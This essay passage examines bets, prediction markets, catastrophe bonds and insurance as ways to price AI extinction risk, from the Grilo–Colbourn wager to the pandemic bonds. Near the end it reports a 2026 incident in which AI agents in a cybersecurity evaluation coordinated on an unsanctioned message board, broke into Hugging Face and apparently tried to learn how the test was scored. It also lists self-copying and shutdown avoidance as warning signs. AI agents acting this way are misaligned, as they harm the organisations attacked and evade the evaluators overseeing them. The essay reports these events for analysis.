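| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | at least 19% a year | about 46% |

Caplan noted that the new terms were much better for him than the old ones. He added that doomers should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

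Readers of Grilo's post quickly repeated Sumner's objection. One said that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later, and argued that the true market for this bet was four-year personal loans. Several others offered to join Grilo's side, one of them for a six-figure sum, which also suggests that Colbourn was paying more than necessary.

Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and the lender might lose his collateral. He also hoped his investments would more than double if the world survived, and he put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. On those numbers he would roughly break even. But he said the bet appealed to him mainly because of what PauseAI could do with the money and because it showed he was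 serious.

### Default and collateral

Grilo thinks extinction by 2028 is practically impossible, so for him the bet depends almost entirely on whether Colbourn will pay. He compared it with investing in a fund of global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year above inflation. Over 3.67 years, that would turn €1 into €1.20. Colbourn had promised €2 for every €1, so Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the promised payment for the bet to match the fund, and he expected 90%.

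In 2017, Caplan's readers worried about default. One said the bet depended on both men or their estates remembering it and bothering to settle, on real interest rates staying low, and on the world not ending. The reader thought the first mattered most. Forgetting is a real danger with small sums. A blogger on Econlib won $25 on a bet that no nuclear attack would kill ten or more people before late October 2021, and learned of the win only because the loser, Chris Koresko, got in touch. Their agreement cancelled the debt if neither remembered it within two weeks of the due date.

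The risk of default on a doomsday bet also depends on the belief being bet on. A believer who becomes more frightened has less reason to save for a repayment they don't expect to make, and less reason to care what people will think of them in 2028. One of Grilo's readers argued that someone who thinks the world is almost certainly ending within four years, and that money might prevent it, should spend everything and worry about their reputation in the unlikely event that they survive. The reader concluded that nobody could rationally accept such a bet in good faith.

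Colbourn answered that he was only about 60% sure of doom, and that people who damage shared trust for short-term gain are partly why the danger exists. He said he valued his public reputation at more than the sums at stake, though he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Grilo trusted him partly because Grilo expected the world to look much the same in 2027, so Colbourn would not be much more worried than before. Reputation works best as security when the believer is only moderately afraid, so the design is hard to extend to people with the highest p(doom).

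The usual protection against default is collateral, but it defeats the purpose of a prepaid bet. To get €10,000 for PauseAI, Colbourn would have to lock up at least €20,000 until 2028. If he has that much to spare, he could give PauseAI €10,000 and still have the other €10,000 free. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, because he gave himself an even chance of surviving that long, so tying up part of it would make little difference to him. That is a fair reply given his odds, but someone who thought catastrophe 95% likely would want to keep far less in reserve.

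A building is more promising, because the owner can keep living in it or collecting rent until the end. Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house if he lost. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. Colbourn had also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money, and smart contracts, programs that release cryptocurrency automatically. Escrow ties up the funds and requires both sides to trust the holder. A smart contract needs collateral worth far more than the debt, because cryptocurrency prices can collapse.

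### Spending the money on prevention

Several readers thought Colbourn would lose either way, since he would have to pay double if he was wrong and would be dead if he was right. Another reader explained that Colbourn was using the money to try to prevent a catastrophe. If €10,000 helped to stop or delay one, that would be worth far more to him than the extra he would have to repay.

Colbourn confirmed that this was his main reason. He thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than twice as much money in 2028. If so, he would gain from the deal even if he were certain to repay it, and his acceptance is almost no evidence of his p(doom). It may show that he expects the decisive period to come soon, and it certainly shows that he thinks campaigning works. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% and great faith in PauseAI could sensibly accept the same terms.

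One critic thought it slightly bad for people to take bets they expect to lose money on, hope the publicity for their cause makes up for the loss, and present the bet as a plain statement of belief. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, but the objection still matters to anyone trying to learn from the odds, who cannot tell whether they reflect fear, impatience or campaigning. Colbourn also worried about how the bet would look, because he had wanted to bet against an "e/acc", someone who thinks AI should develop as fast as possible, but found an opponent from his own circle instead. Caplan, who says "Bah!" to AI extinction, was closer to the opponent he wanted.

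### Wagers that must outlast the bettors

The doubter pays in advance when the bet is on extinction, because nobody would be left to settle it afterwards. If the expected catastrophe would leave survivors, the two sides can settle after it, but they have to keep the money, the terms and a judge in place for decades. *Long Term Bets* describes three methods. Friends can confirm a bet by email. If there is more money or less trust, bettors can put the stakes in a joint investment account. If there is very little trust, they can use Long Bets, a public website that holds the money.

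Long Bets grew out of a wager on the collapse of civilisation. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, then an editor at Wired, was interviewing Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer. Kelly bet him $1,000 that the world of 2020 would not be "even close" to suffering three disasters at once: worthless currencies worldwide, serious fighting between rich and poor, and large-scale environmental damage. They gave their cheques to William Patrick, who edited both men's books. Sale called his list of disasters "quickly contrived and very imperfect" in CounterPunch's *2020: The Incipient Bet* (2019).

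*Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reprints the ruling Patrick made on the last day of 2020. He gave the environmental round to Sale and the economic round to Kelly, and called the third a toss-up with an edge to Sale. But the wording required all three disasters to converge, so Kelly won what Patrick called "a squeaker". Kelly had expected an easy victory, and admitted afterwards that "close" was a poor word for a bet because it is completely arbitrary.

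Sale did not accept the ruling. *Rad Geek People's Daily's He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad (2021)* quotes his reply to Wired, "I cannot accept that I lost", along with Kelly's response, which supplied the title. According to the encyclopedia article *Kirkpatrick Sale*, he never paid the $1,000. The two men had a judge and a written record but no real collateral, because a cheque leaves the money in its writer's account.

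Long Bets fixed that weakness. Kelly and Stewart Brand, who founded the early online community The Well, started it in 2002, and Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002), in *Wanna Bet?*, introduced the first wagers in Wired. Business Insider reports that two grants from Jeff Bezos paid for the launch. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the site. The main provisions in the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* are these:

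- A bet must run for at least two years and concern something of social or scientific importance. Both sides use their real names and publish their arguments.
- Each side stakes at least $200, always at even odds, and one side wins everything.
- Both sides pay in full at the start. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of the growth to run the site, and leaves the other half in the pot.
- The winnings go to a charity that the winner has chosen. For tax purposes the stakes are donations from the day of the bet.
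- If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, that settles the matter. Otherwise the foundation decides.

The foundation already has the money, so the loser cannot withhold it, and the bet is public, so nobody has to remember it. A charity can outlive the bettor, and if it closes, the foundation may pick a similar one. The foundation says it cannot legally guarantee that the winnings will reach the chosen charity, so bettors still depend on its honesty and survival. They sign an agreement designed to protect the foundation in a country that the foundation says "outlaws private gambling". By 2013 the Long Now Foundation (2013) had judged bets on subjects including the Russian software industry and the distance Americans drive.

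The rules make Long Bets poor at measuring probabilities, though. Even odds suit two people who each think they will probably win, but not someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts extinction within a decade at over 10% and would need odds of up to nine to one. Bettors must be more confident still because the foundation takes half of the growth. Suppose two people stake $1,000 each for ten years and the fund earns 7% a year. If the foundation takes its half at the end, the winning charity gets $2,967. Either bettor could instead have invested $1,000 and given their charity $1,967. A bettor who cares only about that charity must therefore be at least 66% confident of winning, or about 70% if the foundation takes its share every year.

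A bet on extinction would work even less well on Long Bets. The believer would put up money at the start, could not spend any of it before extinction, and would win it for a charity that no longer existed by then. Long Bets prevents default by locking up both stakes, but a prepaid bet works only if the believer can spend the money. No one has found a way to give the doubter full security and the believer full use of the money, except perhaps with an asset like a house.

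### The Rees–Pinker wager

A bet on a partial catastrophe fits the Long Bets rules much better, and the site has hosted a famous one. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400.

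Rees argued that biotechnology would soon give thousands or even millions of people the ability to cause such a disaster, and that no government could police them all. Pinker replied that people find disasters probable when they can easily imagine them, that pessimists are seen as serious, and that an extreme event that has never happened is unlikely. He also thought very few people were both eager for senseless destruction and competent enough to engineer a superbug. Under the bet's terms, casualty figures would come from public health bodies and were meant to include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead.

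COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. Nobody disputed the number, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed to humans from animals. Rees and Pinker discussed the result in the first week of January 2021, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article they wrote together. Most experts then favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men agreed at once to wait for clearer evidence. By June, when the laboratory theory had gained ground, they thought the bet might never be settled.

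In 2022, Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet with a different question. Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, reports that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that COVID-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) was the test. Forecasters put the probability at 1% when the question closed, and it resolved as "no". The Long Bets rules let living bettors settle a bet by agreement, so Pinker has won.

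Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, admits that the original terms of his bet with Rees were too vague to settle, and that winning does not answer the scientific question. A few weeks before the deadline, he had told Ridley that he expected to win and that he now put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees had also come to think a leak more likely than not, so both men thought the disaster Rees had predicted had probably happened, but Pinker still won the bet.

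The new test depended on what a few institutions were willing to say in public. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, went through the list and found little chance of a verdict either way. China's agency was never going to blame China, Public Health England no longer existed, and most of the others had expressed no view. His remarks about their motives are partisan, but these obstacles would have existed however the pandemic started. In January 2025, weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. Its view would not have counted even before the deadline, because it is an intelligence agency. Fortune (2025) reported that the judgement came from a new analysis of existing intelligence, and that officials thought the question might never be resolved because China would not cooperate.

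The bettors' wishes also conflicted with their financial interests. Rees had always hoped to lose. When Ridley congratulated him on winning, he answered, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan", because he feared that identifying a culprit would worsen relations between the United States and China. With $400 at stake and the money going to charity, neither bettor had much financial reason to push for an answer. A bet on a disaster in which an AI company or a government is the suspect could meet the same reluctance and the same trouble establishing the cause.

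More recent bettors have tried to avoid this trouble by choosing the test at the start. The sceptic Michael Shermer has bet $1,000 that three American scientific bodies, including NASA, will not confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by the end of 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed by 2030'* (2026). That is easier to judge than whether aliens exist, though Shermer would also win if aliens were discovered but the three bodies were slow to accept it. Scott Alexander, who argued for a natural origin of COVID-19, bet one or more supporters of the laboratory theory on the new evidence that would emerge over a set period, as he reveals in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. He had kept the terms secret until that post so that his readers' knowledge of them would not bias the result.

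## Contracts on warning signs and partial losses

People cannot collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but they can bet on events that might come first or on much smaller disasters. A contract on a warning sign, such as an AI system copying itself onto computers that its owner does not control, would settle while traders and exchanges still existed. Insurers and bond investors already price disasters that cause billions of dollars in losses but leave most people alive. All of these become proxy contracts when someone uses their prices as evidence about extinction, but a proxy's price can be accurate without providing any information relevant to the dispute over AI.

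### What the price of a warning sign leaves out

A standard rule of probability connects a person's belief about the catastrophe with their belief about the sign:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sign) × P(sign) + P(catastrophe | no sign) × P(no sign)

The vertical bar means "given". A market on the warning sign provides P(sign), and P(no sign) is 100% minus that. The market does not provide the other two numbers, which are the probabilities of catastrophe with and without the sign.

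Suppose a worried forecaster puts the catastrophe at 50%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give the sign a 30% chance:

| Belief | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 30% | 30% |
| Catastrophe, if the sign appears | 85% | 2.4% |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 35% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe overall | 50% | 1% |

If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both value a $1 contract on the warning sign at 30 cents, they have no reason to trade with each other. The price would be 30 cents whether the market was full of worried forecasters or sceptics.

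On average, settlement would not narrow the gap between them either. If the sign appears, the gap grows from 49 percentage points to 82.6, and if it does not, the gap shrinks to 34.6. Weighting those by 30% and 70% gives 49 again. Whenever two people give a sign the same probability, they expect to end up, on average, as far apart as they began.

A contract on a warning sign is useful when the two sides disagree about how likely the sign is. Suppose both accept that the catastrophe has a 62.5% chance if the sign appears and cannot happen without it. The worried forecaster, who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 50%, must then give the sign an 80% chance, and the sceptic, who puts it at 1%, must give the sign 1.6%. If a contract pays $1 when the sign appears, both expect to profit from trading it at any price between 1.6 and 80 cents. After it settles, both will put the chance of catastrophe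 at 62.5% if the sign appeared, or at zero if it did not. An observer who shares their assumptions about the sign can also multiply the contract's price by 0.625 to get a probability of catastrophe, so a price of 32 cents implies 20%.

In real disputes, two people may disagree both about how likely a warning sign is and about what it would mean. Settling a bet on the sign then transfers money and changes reputations, but doesn't bring their views much closer together.

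### The Olympiad wager

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have argued for years about how AI will develop. Christiano expects a transition that is fast by historical standards but gradual enough to show up in the economy first, while Yudkowsky expects something more abrupt. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest where high-school students attempt six problems worth seven points each.

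In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which they staked only their reputations. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, but Yudkowsky never gave a number for that.

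An observer can score such a wager by comparing the probabilities the two men gave to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that result twice the probability Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky's view two to one. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, an eighth of a bit. He later softened the rule because neither man had thought about the question for long.

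Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to 40%. The rule above gives the other half of that statement. With an 8% chance of gold, his figure in a world without one would have to be:

(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92 ≈ 0.237

Four years without a gold medal would therefore have lowered his estimate by little more than one point. If someone thinks a sign is unlikely, seeing it changes their estimate a lot, but not seeing it changes their estimate very little.

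In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. A Manifold market on the wager had been at 45% at one point before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and resolved "yes" once Christiano had confirmed the result.

Christiano lost on the medal, but his more confident claim survived because no AI system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. He had said in advance that he would change his mind less in that case. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) calls the outcome "not super clear cut" for this reason, and treats the method as bigger news than the medal. Christiano had mainly worried that conventional theorem-proving software would get lucky in a year with mechanical problems, but general-purpose language models won gold working in ordinary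 prose without tools. A contract on the medal would have paid the same amount for either kind of system.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal should surprise only people who had not been following the field, because earlier systems could already solve problems of about that difficulty. The contest happened to have five problems within AI systems' reach and one far beyond it, so it could not distinguish moderate from rapid progress.

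Neither man had expected the result to settle their larger argument. Christiano wrote that it would bear little on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on theorem proving. Yudkowsky stressed that they had turned to the Olympiad only after he had listed several events he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw no good way for Yudkowsky to win such a bet before the last moment. He also reported that they had looked for things Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would settle "before the end of days". When the medal came, one reader admitted to having lost track of which theories had led to the disagreement.

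### Metal prices and the population bomb

The best-known wager of this kind concerned overpopulation. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet anyone that the price of a raw material of their choice would not rise faster than inflation by a date they chose, as long as it was more than a year away. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted with his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren. Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve.

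They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the loser would pay the difference between $1,000 and the inflation-adjusted value of the same quantities. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the metals together lost 58% of their inflation-adjusted value, so in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

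The two sides had clearly made different predictions about the warning sign, and it was easy to measure. But one decade of metal prices also reflects recessions, new mines and the collapse of a cartel that had propped up tin prices. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the wager from other starting years since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than he lost. The investor Jeremy Grantham extended the original bet to 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in China, and found Ehrlich ahead on four of the five metals.

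A win for Ehrlich would not have shown that famine was coming, either, because copper may become expensive when the world is running out of it or when a billion people are getting electricity. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, including one that the years 2002–2004 would be warmer on average than 1992–1994. Simon refused because he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He compared the offer to betting on the condition of a running track when the argument was about how fast the athletes would run. His refusal shows the limit of the method, since a bet on temperature cannot settle a dispute about what a warmer world would do to people.

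### Questions that would divide forecasters on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find better warning signs systematically. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists in AI or related fields, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

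The participants spent weeks reading and debating the other side under a moderator, for a median of 31 hours among the experts and 80 among the superforecasters. They then searched for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and were expected to change someone's mind about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. To score a candidate, the researchers needed each person's probability that the warning sign would appear, and their probabilities of catastrophe with and without it. The table above gives these numbers. An ordinary market would have provided only the probability of the warning sign.

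One of the best questions was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if years of AI progress passed without such a finding.

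Few other questions would shift both groups' forecasts much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies and to AI systems caught seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Popular questions, such as how AI will affect the economy in the near term, would shift forecasts little.

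Even a top question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points. That is disappointing, though it is partly because the sceptics' estimates started so low. A sceptic at 0.12% who became ten times as worried would reach 1.2%, still nearly 19 points below the concerned group. Almost all the movement in percentage points would therefore have to come from the concerned group lowering its estimates. For at least half the members of each group, some question was 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. That is respectable for a question that settles 70 years early, but it leaves most of the disagreement unresolved. Much of the disagreement concerned the decades after 2030, which no contract that settles by then can test.

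In a companion project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for warning signs by interviewing 21 AI experts, who named events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction and then said what would change it further if those events occurred. *Conditional on the following events*, a Manifold market built from the results, lists several, including AI causing an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, revenue from deep learning doubling every two years until then, and somebody shutting down an AI system before 2050 because it was seeking power.

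Eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts. The experts' questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Eight judges is a small sample, and the experts' questions may still be only slightly informative, but the comparison suggests that the popular questions were not chosen for how informative they are. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of the best indicators to the public, together with the question of whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000 people.

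### How the wording decides the payout

A good question still needs a settlement rule, and small differences in the rule can reverse the result. The Olympiad medal was about as clear a sign as anyone could ask for, with an official score and a fixed date. Traders could nevertheless hold correct beliefs about it and lose:

| Contract on a gold medal in 2025 | What the rule required | Result |
|---|---|---|
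| Manifold, on the Christiano–Yudkowsky wager | Either man accepts that an AI has done it | "Yes" |
| Manifold, on a public system | The AI was publicly accessible before the contest | "No" |
| Polymarket | One of two prize bodies shows that an AI has won its challenge | Last listed trades had "Yes" at 0.1 cents |

The Polymarket contract attracted about $1 million in trading, according to *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*. One of its two judges, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the winning system to be open source before the contest began, but OpenAI had used an unreleased experimental model. In 2021, Yudkowsky had called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and insisted on betting on technical ability instead. Kalshi's contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee, as well as on the trading firm XTX Markets.

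*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces several hundred words by Christiano on how he would judge the result. The system had to finish within the contestants' four and a half hours a day. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report whichever one won, and nobody could adjust the software after seeing the problems. Anyone who translated the problems into formal language could not make them easier. If the grading were in doubt, he would settle the bet at his own estimate of the chance of a gold. The two men had left it unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, and Christiano said he would have gone up to 10% for the later date.

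Exchanges face the same trouble with events that millions of people watch live. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes an argument over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing on stage at the Super Bowl counted as a "performance". Polymarket decided it did, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

An AI disaster would be much harder to judge, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called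 the break-in a "warning shot".

Suppose four exchanges had each listed a contract on an AI disaster in 2026, with four different rules. The break-in would settle them like this:

| The contract pays if | Settlement |
|---|---|
| AI agents break into another organisation's computers without permission | "Yes" |
| An "AI incident" occurs, meaning that an AI system's use or malfunction leads to harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure | Probably "yes", if the judge counts the intrusion as harm |
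| AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | "No" |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | "No" |

The second rule paraphrases a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2024. The third comes from the glossary of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). Without the third rule's last few words, a "Yes" holder could make a strong case that agents who organised an attack on a secret message board were outside anyone's control. The fourth is the smaller catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

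Even the word "catastrophe" is ambiguous. Trout and colleagues note that insurers use it for losses from hundreds of millions of dollars upwards, while people in AI policy usually mean something vastly larger. Under the insurers' threshold, the July contract would depend on an accountant's estimate of the damage. A contract on whether OpenAI was negligent would take longer to settle. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, and a verdict might take years.

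The break-in would have affected the prices of these contracts differently. The first would have jumped to $1. The fourth might have risen a little, because agents had shown they could organise themselves, or fallen, because OpenAI had strong reason to tighten its controls. Someone who reads only one of these prices could see certainty in the first or no change at all in the fourth.

### Basis risk for someone who wants protection

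People who buy a proxy contract as insurance face a more practical version of the problem. A hospital chain might fear an AI-assisted cyberattack and put the chance of a ruinous loss from one this year at 10%. No one will insure that loss directly, so the chain buys a contract that pays if the government declares a major AI incident. It puts the chance of a declaration at 12%, and the chance of both the loss and a declaration at 6%.

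Half of the contract's payouts would then come in years when the hospitals had lost nothing, and the contract would pay nothing in four out of every ten years when they did suffer the loss. This mismatch is the basis risk. Contracts that pay based on the buyer's actual losses would avoid it, but someone would have to investigate every claim, and a buyer who knows the losses are covered may take less care to prevent them.

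Hedging of this kind also pushes up the price, so a rise may mean only that more hospitals want protection.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Catastrophe bonds are the largest existing market in which investors bet directly on disasters. Insurers mostly use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. A simple one works like this:

1. An insurer or government, called the sponsor, wants protection against a specified disaster and arranges for the sale of $100 million of bonds.
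2. Investors pay the $100 million, known as the principal, into a trust, which holds it in very safe assets.
3. The sponsor pays a yearly premium. The investors receive this and the interest on the safe assets, and the two together make up the coupon.
4. The bond contract defines a trigger, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude in a certain area.
5. If the trigger occurs, the sponsor takes some or all of the principal. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

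The money is in the trust from the beginning, so the sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether anyone can pay. Vasco Grilo lacked this security in his bet with Greg Colbourn. The arrangement works because the side that fears the disaster wants the money afterward, to rebuild, and doesn't need to spend it beforehand.

The coupon implies a probability. Take a one-year bond on which investors lose everything if the trigger occurs. The safe interest rate is r, and the bond pays an extra c on top. An investor who puts in $1 gets 1 + r + c if nothing happens and zero if it does, and could have had 1 + r for certain elsewhere. If p is the probability of the trigger, the two choices are equally good when:

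(1 − p) × (1 + r + c) = 1 + r

which gives:

p = c / (1 + r + c)

If the safe rate is 4% and the bond pays an extra 6%, the break-even probability of the trigger is 0.06 / 1.10, or about 5.5%. Anyone who thinks the trigger is less likely than that should expect the bond to return more than the safe rate.

Investors usually want more than to break even, since they could lose all their money at once. If they demand a coupon three times as large as their expected loss, an extra 6% implies a probability of only about 2%. The break-even figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the probability investors assign to the disaster. They accept fairly modest rewards on hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the rest of their savings, but an AI catastrophe probably would hit those savings. Trout and colleagues note that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns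 on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. Buyers of an AI bond could lose their principal in the same week as their shares collapsed, so they would want a large coupon even if they thought the disaster very unlikely.

### The pandemic bonds of 2017

The closest precedent for a bond on a global catastrophe is the World Bank's pandemic bonds. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of them to fund an emergency response in poor countries, and arranged another $105 million of similar cover through swaps. The safer of the two classes of bond covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid 6.5% above a standard interest rate. The riskier class covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.1% above it. On the break-even formula, 11.1% corresponds to about a 10% chance per year of losing everything.

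The trigger was meant to be objective. It depended on official death counts, how long an outbreak had lasted, whether it was still growing and whether it had crossed a border. These conditions soon produced a clear case of basis risk. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Olga Jonas (2019), an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in *Pandemic bonds* that the design was bound to fail for Ebola.

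COVID-19 triggered the bonds, but not until April 2020, when the disease had already killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. The rules required 12 weeks to pass from the start of a coronavirus outbreak, after which an outside firm had to confirm that cases were still rising in the eligible countries. Holders of the riskier class lost all their principal, and holders of the safer class lost a sixth. The bonds and swaps together released about $196 million for 64 of the world's poorest countries, a tiny sum compared with the cost of the pandemic. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

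The bonds paid and nobody defaulted, but they were less useful as a source of information. The coupon reflected the chance that a few death counts would satisfy a complicated formula before July 2020, so an investor who expected a terrible epidemic confined to one country still had good reason to buy.

### Why nobody has issued an AI catastrophe bond

AI disasters have no standard measure comparable to an earthquake's magnitude or a hurricane's wind speed. A sponsor could choose a trigger that is easy to measure, such as how many hours a leading AI provider's service is offline. That might suit a company that depends on the service, but it would miss a system that escapes control while continuing to run normally. A trigger based on total losses would fit the disaster better, but someone would have to prove that AI had caused them, which can take a long time. Martin Rees and Steven Pinker,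 for example, could not settle their wager as written because the origin of COVID-19 was disputed.

Investors would also need a way to estimate the odds. A simple insurance model multiplies the number of disasters expected each year by the average loss from each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI presents a problem before anyone can estimate either number, because nobody can list the events that might happen. They sort disasters into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. A model built only on past events gives the last two groups a probability of zero.

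Their remedy is to write down the missing events. The US government already makes insurers do this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers must estimate their losses from a car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta, given the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write AI scenarios in similar detail and a separate team of underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs, repeating the process so that fewer disasters go unimagined. Keeping the teams apart should stop the writers from tailoring their scenarios to the numbers. The process might also calm people, because a frightening story often looks less likely once its author has to spell out every step. But the probabilities would still be expert judgements that may never be tested.

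Some writers have suggested that AI catastrophe bonds could reveal the odds of a catastrophe, because investors with private knowledge would compete to price them. Trout and colleagues doubt this because the companies that build the most powerful systems know far more about them than investors do, so investors have to wonder why a company wants to sell the risk. Investors will not buy a bond until someone has done a costly assessment, so the bond cannot replace that work. Catastrophe bonds are also an expensive form of cover, because investors have to put up the whole sum in advance. In cyber insurance, where these bonds already exist, they supply about 0.5% of the cover.

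### Proposals for insuring the largest losses

Ordinary insurance depends on losses being largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten and will almost never see more than 20. If the claims would all come from the failure of one AI model that every firm uses, and that model has a 1% chance of failing, the insurer will face either no claims or 1,000. The average is still ten, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money in reserve.

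The real market looks like the second case. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some companies now explicitly cover errors such as invented facts, others exclude AI altogether, and many older policies don't mention AI. They judged shared dependence on a few models to be the only truly new obstacle. Insurers' contracts may differ from their public statements, so the study doesn't establish what they would pay.

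Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. They do not expect private insurers to bear larger losses, such as those from an engineered pandemic or a failure of critical infrastructure. Their model is American nuclear power, where the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an accident into layers. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest.

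For AI, the middle layer might be a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the companies it covers. Each member would pay for the others' disasters, so it would want to inspect their safety practices. Catastrophe bonds could add some money from outside investors. The government would cover the highest layer of losses. It could demand security measures in return, or share the results of classified tests so that insurers could price the risk more accurately.

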